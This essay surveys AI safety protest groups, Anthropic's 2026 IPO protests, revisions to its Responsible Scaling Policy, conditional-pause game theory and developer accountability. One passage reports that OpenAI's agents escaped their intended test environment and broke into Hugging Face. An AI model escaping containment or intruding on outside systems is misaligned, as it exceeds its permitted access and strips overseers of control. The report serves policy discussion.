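# AI developers and activist groups: public engagement, protest and the charge of regulatory capture

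## AI developers, the groups that oppose them, and what accountability means

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a growing number of advocacy groups (organisations that campaign to change policy or company conduct through lobbying, publicity or protest) have tried to slow or stop these companies. The two sides have more in common than most opponents. In May 2023, the heads of all three companies signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Morgan, 2026). Some of the campaigners have also worked in AI research.

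Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. More than 100 people demonstrated that day outside the company's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with less and less human work. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic's research staff in September, was among them, according to *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (KQED, 2026). Later that day, members of a more radical group, Stop AI, blocked the entrance, and police arrested four people.

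Anthropic had given investors a similar warning. In its share sale documents, Pho noted, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. The protesters and Anthropic thus held similar views of the danger, but they differed over what a company that believes this ought to do.

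Three disputes follow from that difference. One is whether developers should answer such people in public, and whether they should do so through a reply to the press, a debate or a written commitment. Stop AI had sung outside the same building two days earlier, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to a local radio station's request for comment, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). Anthropic may have had a policy of not replying, or its press office may just have been busy in the week of a listing.

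It is also unclear whether protest holds a developer to account. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who spoke at the rally, doubted that it would have much effect on Anthropic's employees, and told reporters that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

The remaining dispute is about motive. Safety-minded companies ask governments for rules, nonprofits that share their fears lobby for similar ones, and critics suspect both of acting out of self-interest. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. As the consultancy SmarterX summarises the charge, big AI developers seek rules that would exclude their rivals and open models, which anyone can download and run.

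### What the groups demand and which tactics they accept

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, had published that March, and the institute is now the group's largest funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if they could guarantee its safety. One test for "more powerful" is whether training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Leading developers exceeded that threshold long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now stop them from training another model like those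 they already sell.

The group's leaders are less committed to the demand for a pause than its wording suggests. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds, da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument that they would drop for a better one, and say that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". They think politicians lack voters who care. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support, and they see their marches as a way to show how many people care and how serious they are. PauseAI does not oppose AI as such. It lets its members use AI tools in their work and uses AI models to translate its website.

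PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. Both groups accept only lawful protest. PauseAI's code of conduct makes each protester responsible for obeying the law. PauseAI US has more detailed rules. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and law-abiding, organisers turn away signs with images such as blood, and someone at each protest is assigned to keep the pavement clear.

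Stop AI wants a permanent ban. It proposes that governments destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, disband the companies that make them, and outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would eventually lower the limit on training to 10^12 operations, which an ordinary laptop performs in seconds, so very little work with neural networks could continue in practice. The group uses civil disobedience, meaning open, non-violent lawbreaking intended to change a law, a policy or a company's conduct. It hopes to draw 3.5% of the US population, or about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on movements that tried to overthrow governments. The largest AI safety protest that da Rui and Fournes could cite had 300 participants.

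Stop the AI Race asks for much less. Its only demand is a conditional pause, in which a company publicly promises to stop developing more capable models if every other major developer credibly does the same. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher and one of the group's organisers, made a version of this demand to Google DeepMind in September 2025, during a hunger strike outside its London office, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). In March 2026 the group marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, after Anthropic had removed a pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Trazzi pointed out in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026). That published policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable.

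A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals make the same one. That makes it easy to give, possibly without meaning it, since its value depends on who would check that the others had stopped. Demanding a conditional promise also attracts people whom a broader slogan would put off. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's elegance and wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

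Many people at these marches have other grievances. QuitGPT, which campaigns to boycott ChatGPT, joined the one in March, according to Futurism. Before the next, in July, Trazzi counted 13 groups and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups of the kind that fight data centres. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that in London in February, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told a similar crowd that they did not agree on everything and listed labour, democracy, art and human dignity among their concerns. On the day of Anthropic's listing, about 30 people gathered outside Nasdaq in New York. They talked about surveillance, immigration enforcement and the environment, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, while Common Dreams' *‘Stop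 the Tech Oligarchs’* quotes a campaigner's fear that workers' pensions would lose money if the AI bubble burst. Such a broad coalition can draw a crowd, but a developer that wanted to satisfy it would have trouble knowing where to start.

Marches, boycotts and blockades are outside strategies, which put public pressure on companies and governments. Other groups prefer inside strategies, working with or within those institutions. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, holds no demonstrations. It persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, whose publisher discloses that it takes money from the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its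 *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* proposes making lawmakers and the public aware of the risk until a ban becomes a national priority. Encode, a US nonprofit that began as a youth campaign, lobbies for AI laws and scrutinises developers' conduct, including OpenAI's change of corporate structure.

The Center for AI Safety works through research and public statements. It organised the May 2023 statement that the three chief executives signed, and it helped build the Remote Labor Index, which tests how many real freelance projects AI agents can complete. The Center describes the index in its newsletter as the first benchmark of its kind. It also protects its reputation. In 2025 it hired the podcaster John Sherman as director of public engagement, but parted with him soon afterwards, when it came out that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

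### The split over lawbreaking

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both came from PauseAI. In February 2024, PauseAI US and Kirchner, who then used the name No AGI, held a lawful protest together outside OpenAI. The two men wanted to chain themselves to the company's doors and block the exit, but PauseAI's leadership would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI the same year.

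In its proposal, Stop AI defends lawbreaking on the grounds that smarter-than-human AI might be a year or two away and that nobody could switch it off, which would make a criminal record a minor concern. It argues that a few people could stop the work directly by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. It cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances, and credits those tactics with the UK's decision to issue no new oil and gas licences.

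PauseAI's case depends on who will join. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which a successful movement needs citizens, reformers inside institutions, rebels, and "change agents" who organise the public. They cast PauseAI as a change agent. They argue that if people saw it as a rebel, it would lose credibility and ordinary citizens would find it harder to take part. Radical activists still have a place in their scheme, and they rule out alliances only with those they expect to foster violence or undermine their long-term aims. So PauseAI and Stop AI disagree partly about dates and partly about whether the movement needs urgency or respectable members more. Someone could accept Stop AI's timetable and still think that a blockade loses more supporters than it gains.

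In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man linked to Stop AI, according to WIRED. Stop AI then announced that Kirchner had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025, although Morgan writes that Reichstadter left amid internal disputes. A year later, when Reichstadter was no longer a member, police arrested him and three others at a Stop AI blockade outside Anthropic. Membership in these groups is loose, so one person's actions are poor evidence of what a group has decided.

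### The opponents who want less regulation

Developers also have critics who think that they and the safety groups already ask for too much. Many of these critics spoke up in late July 2026, when 1,134 AI insiders, including chief executives of leading developers, signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow AI down. Fortune (2026) reports the reasoning that no single company can credibly slow down alone, so a neutral body would have to verify that all of them had slowed down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the replies. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Others saw the letter as an attempt by established firms to keep competitors out.

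Critics from opposing camps, including supporters of regulation, suspect that AI developers do not mean what they say. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said "They could just stop," and a hunger striker outside Anthropic might have said the same. When labs called for a slowdown again in September, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that no government yet requires.

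The activists also face criticism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Critics of the activists have also held at least one gathering on Howard Street, the *Free Fable Protest*, named after one of Anthropic's models. Its organisers accused the federal government of "regulatory retaliation" against the company and promised not to block entrances.

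### What accountability requires

Protesters commonly say that they want to hold developers to account. In a model from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, accountability is a relation between an actor, here a developer, and a forum to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can then question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to 43 real disputes over AI systems.

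Protest is a good way to direct complaints at people who can answer them. The marchers of March 2026 addressed three companies and their chief executives by name, rather than "AI" in general. Pi and colleagues limited their study to cases in which identifiable people put specific demands to identifiable organisations, leaving out manifestos and general online discussion.

The demonstrators then offer themselves as the forum, but the company has no duty to recognise them. Pi and colleagues therefore use the term "accountability-seeking", in which people with little power claim the standing to ask for an account, and the organisation may accept the claim, resist it or find a way around it. In the disputes the researchers studied, organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the ways people could complain, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made a small concession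 and delayed the rest.

US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the serious risks it knows of, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus therefore had to explain catastrophic risk to anyone who bought a share on 19 November, but the company owed no such explanation to the people outside its door, though a catastrophe would affect both groups alike.

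Protesters can shout questions at an AI developer, but a court can compel an answer. Stop AI has tried to use that power. In November 2025 an investigator for its defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to appear at the trial of protesters who had blocked his company's doors. The move was ingenious but limited, because the trial would pass judgement on the protesters, and a judge would decide how much Altman had to say about extinction.

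Protesters supply judgement more readily than any other step in accountability, and the weight of a judgement depends on who makes it. Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spoke with knowledge that most demonstrators lack when he said that "the companies are the problem".

Protest is weakest at imposing consequences. A campaign can drive away a developer's customers and recruits and damage its reputation, and a blockade can disrupt its work for an afternoon, but protesters cannot fine the company, take away a licence or halt a training run. Legislatures, regulators and courts hold those powers, which is why PauseAI seeks politicians' support. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is at work with rules and a process for reviewing models. Such a bill would matter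 more to accountability than any march, and the regulator it created would be a forum in Bovens's full sense.

The model fits some complaints about AI better than others. Pi and colleagues found that the factors shaping the outcome include how tangible a harm is and how clearly it traces back to someone. One success they cite is that of British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their exams. Each student could show what the algorithm had done to them, but nobody can yet show an injury from superintelligence.

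### Timeline to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a pause, with more than 1,000 signatures.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.
- Autumn 2023: The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit, and ControlAI flies a blimp over it.
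- 12 February 2024: PauseAI US and No AGI protest together outside OpenAI.
- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
- February 2025: Police arrest three Stop AI protesters at OpenAI's offices, Transformer reports.
- 1 September 2025: Reichstadter begins a hunger strike outside Anthropic.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, as the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban* records.
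- 21 November 2025: OpenAI tells its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat.
- 28 February 2026: PauseAI (2026) and allied groups march in London.
- 21 March 2026: Stop the AI Race marches on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker uses an incendiary weapon against Altman's home, and PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns it.
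- 11 July 2026: A coalition of 13 groups marches through San Francisco for a conditional pause.
- Late July 2026: 1,134 AI insiders ask the US government for a way to slow AI down.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, and protesters gather in San Francisco and New York.

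## The case for protest

Activists who march on a developer's offices tend to make the same argument. The companies admit that their product could kill everyone, and the people who would die never agreed to the risk. The companies can withdraw their promises of restraint because governments have not made them binding. The activists conclude that the public must pressure the companies directly.

### Warnings, consent and missing laws

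The activists take their first premise from the developers. Trazzi told reporters at the March 2026 march that "it's the lab CEOs themselves" who say the risk is real, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Such statements have since become more specific. In September, Axios quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests.

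The activists' argument is about what a company owes other people given what it believes, so it does not require a chief executive's warning to prove that the danger is real. Executives can be wrong, or can exaggerate the power of what they sell. But a factory owner who thinks his boiler may explode is at fault for running it, even if an engineer later finds it sound. The argument is weaker against a developer whose leaders play down the danger, so the most candid companies are the easiest targets.

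Some protesters object that the public has not consented to the risks of AI. Reichstadter told Futurism that no company had a right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". In autumn 2026, members of Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 people, disrupted a technology industry dinner in London, shouting "We did not consent", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Taken alone, this objection would also rule out power stations and flight paths, which nobody asks each resident to approve. People accept such risks through governments, which license the activity, inspect it and can refuse it. The objection is much stronger where no public body has weighed the risk on everyone's behalf, so the premise about consent depends on the premise about governments.

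That premise is partly true. Donald Trump said in autumn 2026 that he wanted AI companies to "self-police", Formosa Deportiva reports, although the companies were among those asking for rules. But California, New York and the European Union have begun to make frontier developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) noted. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that lawmakers had not come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. The evidence supports activists if they say that governments have left companies to decide whether to continue, but not if they say that governments have done nothing.

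### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Activists who argue that voluntary promises do not last most often cite Anthropic's. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, each with stricter protection against theft and misuse than the last. It committed to "pause the scaling" if its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic repeated that it would not train more powerful models until the necessary safeguards were in place.

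Anthropic's promise to pause training had an exception from the start, and later versions broadened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research institute GovAI, traces the changes. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being on course to cause imminent global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still said "we will pause training" until the required security was in place. But a footnote added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without them. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government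 to act.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

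Anthropic's main reason was that the level of danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement gave two further reasons. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, some safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The think tank RAND had judged that its own highest security standard, meant to stop theft by the most capable states, was impossible to meet at present.

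Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside Anthropic for about a year, gave another reason. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

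This admission supports the activists' case more than Anthropic's. A company that judges its own models will feel pressure whenever an honest finding would cost it money. Removing the penalty reduces that pressure, but the company still judges itself. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about the new reports, for which Anthropic chooses its own goals, assesses its own progress and needs an outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic (2026) partly addressed this complaint by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

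Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they came to prefer an open change to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that no existing safeguard had become weaker. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might treat the change as permission to weaken theirs.

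The activists care as much about how Anthropic changes the policy as about the new wording. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore read about the decision, but they have no say in it and cannot penalize the company for it. The core of the case for protest as accountability is that when a company answers to no outsider for such a decision, a demonstration outside its offices, a boycott or a resignation at least attaches some consequence to it.

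Karnofsky would reply that people should judge a revision on its merits and not treat an early draft as a "sacred cow". A rigid promise can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong precaution, and he thinks the old policy was doing that. This is a fair defence of the revision, but accepting it means accepting the activists' premise that the policy restrains Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees with it.

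### How a conditional pause would work

The organisers of Stop the AI Race argue that if Anthropic would lose too much by stopping alone, it can promise to stop together with the other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

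The table below shows the puzzle for two developers, with invented numbers. "Racing" means continuing to build more capable models. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell, and a higher number is better for the company that receives it.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. They get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. An unconditional promise from A to pause does not help, because B would race and leave A with 0, which is Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

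Now suppose that A promises to pause if B does, and that B believes it. If B races, A races too and gets 1, as it would have without the promise. B now gets 1 by racing, since A will race as well, and 3 by pausing, so it does better to pause. Keeping the promise requires a sacrifice from A only if B pauses, since A then gives up the 4 it could have had by racing alone.

The event page of Stop The AI Race asked each chief executive to promise to pause "if every other lab does the same". If even one lab kept going, none of the others would have to pause. A chief executive who expects a rival to keep going can therefore gain goodwill by making the promise without changing what the lab does.

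Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The table already includes this incentive, since B gets 4 by racing while A pauses. His objection succeeds only if such a company would also refuse a joint pause. A developer in third place might refuse if it preferred a dangerous race it could win to safely staying third. If B valued a joint pause at ½ instead of 3, it would race whatever A promised, and only a law or treaty that changed B's payoffs could stop it.

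Verification matters because B could announce a pause and secretly go on training. Let *p* be the chance that A finds out, and suppose that A then resumes, which leaves both with 1. B can expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, if it cheats and 3 if it pauses honestly, so it does better by being honest only if *p* is greater than one third. If winning the race alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. Inspectors therefore have to be better at detecting secret training when a company believes it would gain more by being first to superintelligence.

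Inspection is hard because training a model can't be seen from outside and needs only a data centre with suitable hardware, as Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* points out. In a July 2026 letter, AI insiders including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stopped short of calling for a pause and conceded that the tools for coordinating one did not yet exist, according to The Decoder. Someone would also have to say when the pause began, because two companies that have each promised to pause if the other does can both keep their promises without stopping, each waiting for the other.

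The marchers want Anthropic to be required to stop if every rival verifiably stops, and its policy already contains something close to this. Anthropic promises that if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It might well be in that position if its rivals stopped. But the promise covers only models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and Anthropic would decide whether its own argument was strong enough.

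In principle, a conditional pause also answers the objection that pausing favours less careful developers. The objection has more force against demands that one company stop at once, such as Reichstadter's during his 2025 hunger strike. Elliot Callender, who began a fast outside Anthropic in November 2026, told Tom's Hardware that the company should stop using AI to improve AI and put all its money into lobbying for a treaty between two countries. A company that had given up its lead might find that few governments listened. But a short halt need not be ruinous. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after the Hugging Face break-in, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra in September. That was a partial pause by one company, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long halt.

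### Elmore's case for outside pressure

A developer will not make even a promise that requires no sacrifice unless somebody asks for it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued since 2023 that too few people ask. People worried about AI had put most of their effort into inside strategies such as technical research, jobs at AI companies and quiet advice to officials. She reasoned that one more campaigner could add a great deal because so few people worked on public pressure. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI member, draws on her argument to add that campaigning and research use different skills, so campaigning need not take people away from research.

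Elmore thinks outside pressure also lets insiders ask for more. A lobbyist who proposes compulsory safety tests looks extreme if nobody wants anything stronger, but moderate if protesters want development to stop. Evaluators who need a developer's permission to test its models have to avoid offending it, but they could ask harder questions if refusing access made the developer look bad in public. Elmore also wants to shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that it is safe before building it.

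For evidence she points to the campaigns against slavery, for women's suffrage and for Prohibition in the United States. These show that advocacy can succeed, but not how often it does, because she chose only movements that won. *Explaining the Joke* concedes that Prohibition was a bad policy, so a campaign's success doesn't prove that its aim was wise.

The same essay considers the objection that it is too early to demand a pause. Politicians will respond to only so many alarms, so a movement that demands a pause now may use up goodwill it will need later. A pause is also unlikely before a "warning shot", an undeniable failure of AI that shifts public opinion. The essay replies that people interpret a shock using ideas they already have. It argues that American liberals tend to see AI as hype that harms marginalised people, while conservatives tend to see it as a race the country must win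 against China. Once those views have hardened, people will fit new evidence to them. Delay also lets businesses and households come to depend on AI, as they did on fossil fuels, which makes any later restriction more expensive.

Events in 2026 give some support to the reply. Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident. They reached 681 in the week when Coxon, on leaving Anthropic, warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because PauseAI already existed, it could take those people in and organise protests in Paris, London and Berlin. However, more sign-ups don't show that protest leads to laws, and Trump made his remark about self-policing in the same season. It is also unclear from the figures whether earlier campaigning had made officials less willing to listen.

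False alarms are a related worry. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone, on evidence as unclear as its biology tests, most people would have seen it as "crying wolf". Campaigners run the same risk whenever they put a date on the danger. A statement by Stop AI cited a hint from Altman that OpenAI might achieve AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work, in 2025. In September 2026 Axios was still describing a new OpenAI model as a leap towards AGI. Elmore's argument about the burden of proof holds up better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A campaigner can say that nobody has shown these systems to be safe, and another year without a catastrophe will not refute that. But this is a less striking message than extinction by 2030, and a movement that needs crowds may find it hard to stick to.

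### Breaking the law in an emergency

Some activists think lawful pressure is too slow. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter said "civil resistance works" during an earlier protest over abortion, and that he called it the way to get radical change "in the shortest time necessary". Stop AI applies the same reasoning to AI when it holds that a criminal record matters little compared with extinction. This argument requires only a modest chance that a company's work will kill everyone, but it also assumes that no court or legislature will act in time.

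The argument also challenges those who share the fear but stay within the law. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. *Explaining the Joke* attributes PauseAI's restraint to the concern that lawbreaking would keep ordinary people from joining. That explains the gap better than the sceptical view that advocates do not believe what they say.

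The essay also explains the reasoning of those who disagree, which it takes from Roger Hallam, a British climate activist. Hallam argues that if the authorities ignore disruption, the protests grow, and if they overreact, the protesters win sympathy. Most onlookers may dislike the tactic, but that matters little to him because the disruption is meant to attract the small minority who are ready to act. He assumes that persuading the majority is no longer enough to make democratic institutions respond. PauseAI rejects that assumption, since it spends much of its effort on voters and legislators.

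An argument based only on the scale of the danger has no natural limit. If preventing extinction justifies a blockade, it could also justify arson. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observed that a radicalised young man might see burning down a house as the lesser evil. To justify peaceful lawbreaking and nothing worse, the argument must also show that the act would reduce the danger and that no less harmful act would work as well. High stakes do not establish this, because they also make mistakes more harmful. If a blockade had a 1% chance of bringing a pause closer and a 2% chance of delaying it by the same amount, a greater danger would be a stronger reason against the blockade.

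### Whom the protesters speak for

Stop AI says in its statement that it "exercises the will of the people", citing a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should aim to prevent superintelligence. The crowds at protests appear less representative of the public. Transformer put the March 2026 march at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Nobody elected the protesters, and supporting regulation in a poll does not mean supporting a blockade or the permanent ban on general AI that Stop AI wants.

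Protesters can reply that nobody elected the developers either, and that developers, unlike marchers, impose their decisions on everyone if the danger is real. This argument works for a group that asks elected governments to decide. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, for example, describes the group's task as bringing citizens, politicians and industry together by democratic means, including protest. The argument is weaker for people who try to stop the research themselves, because they would be deciding for everyone, as they accuse the companies of doing.

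Before the March protest, SFist (2026) complained that the organisers had not said what they wanted to accomplish during a pause. *Explaining the Joke* answers with a thought experiment about an international pause that lasts only five minutes but that governments really enforce. The pause would be useless for research, but to get it, countries would have had to negotiate a treaty, set up monitoring and give up some sovereignty, and their citizens would have had to understand the issue well enough to demand it. Countries that could do this could also decide how long to stop. On this view, public consent is part of the goal, so a pause that a few hundred activists somehow forced on the companies would not achieve most of it.

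It also means the activists need the public to share their goals. The essay's author has handed out flyers in the street and estimates that a quarter to a half of the people they spoke to were open to the idea that AI could end humanity. Most of the others did not object, but they paid more attention to talk of unemployment, military uses or deepfakes.

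## Whether developers should answer their opponents in public

The activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025. That day he left a letter with the security guard in the lobby, asking Dario Amodei, the chief executive, for a meeting about the dangers of AI. Two weeks later Anthropic had not publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

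Some people think Amodei owed him an answer. Others think a company has good reasons not to engage, and some activists think their movement should not want such meetings.

### The case for answering

Reichstadter told Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". His demand builds on the protesters' complaint that nobody asked for their consent. A developer that believes its product could kill everyone has power over people who never dealt with it and cannot escape the danger, much as a mining company does over the village below its dam. The mining company owes the villagers an account of the dam's safety even if they have never bought anything from it.

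Defenders of the developers sometimes reply that executives have every reason to be careful, because they and their families would die in the same catastrophe. That incentive is real, but people with a lot to gain are good at persuading themselves that a risk is small, and outsiders cannot tell from the incentive alone whether an executive's reasoning is sound.

Public replies also help to expose bad arguments. Conjecture, the start-up from which ControlAI grew, has a standing offer to debate AI risk in good faith. Conjecture's *A standing offer for public debates on AI* argues that public debate forces people either to stay consistent over time or to change their minds when new evidence appears. A company can talk to investors about growth, recruits about safety and lawmakers about China, and no one may compare the three accounts until an opponent does. Activists would face the same scrutiny.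 Stop AI, for instance, would have to defend a limit on training that an ordinary laptop exceeds in seconds.

In October 2026, Amodei wrote a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes by Anthropic. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed with parts of the reply but asked for "more like this please, from everyone".

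Another argument for answering is that silence pushes critics towards harsher tactics. PauseAI describes people who feel so powerless that they have lost faith in the democratic process, and thinks this feeling can, at its worst, end in violence. An answer from a developer might persuade some of them that words still have an effect. Reichstadter's history is poor evidence for this argument. He wrote a letter, fasted for 30 days, and in November 2026 stood outside the same building with a megaphone calling for "mass collective action", as KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports. But police had already arrested him for barricading OpenAI's doors before he wrote the letter, so Anthropic's silence cannot explain why he turned to disruption.

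### The race to the top

Amodei has a further reason to argue in public, which follows from his account of why Anthropic builds frontier models. In a race to the bottom, companies drop safeguards to keep up with each other. Amodei's "race to the top" theory is that one company can reverse this by showing that a developer can build the technology responsibly and still compete, which raises the standard for the whole industry. He told Calvin that the effect is far stronger when the company setting the example is at the frontier. Anthropic therefore has to keep building some of the most capable models for the theory to work.

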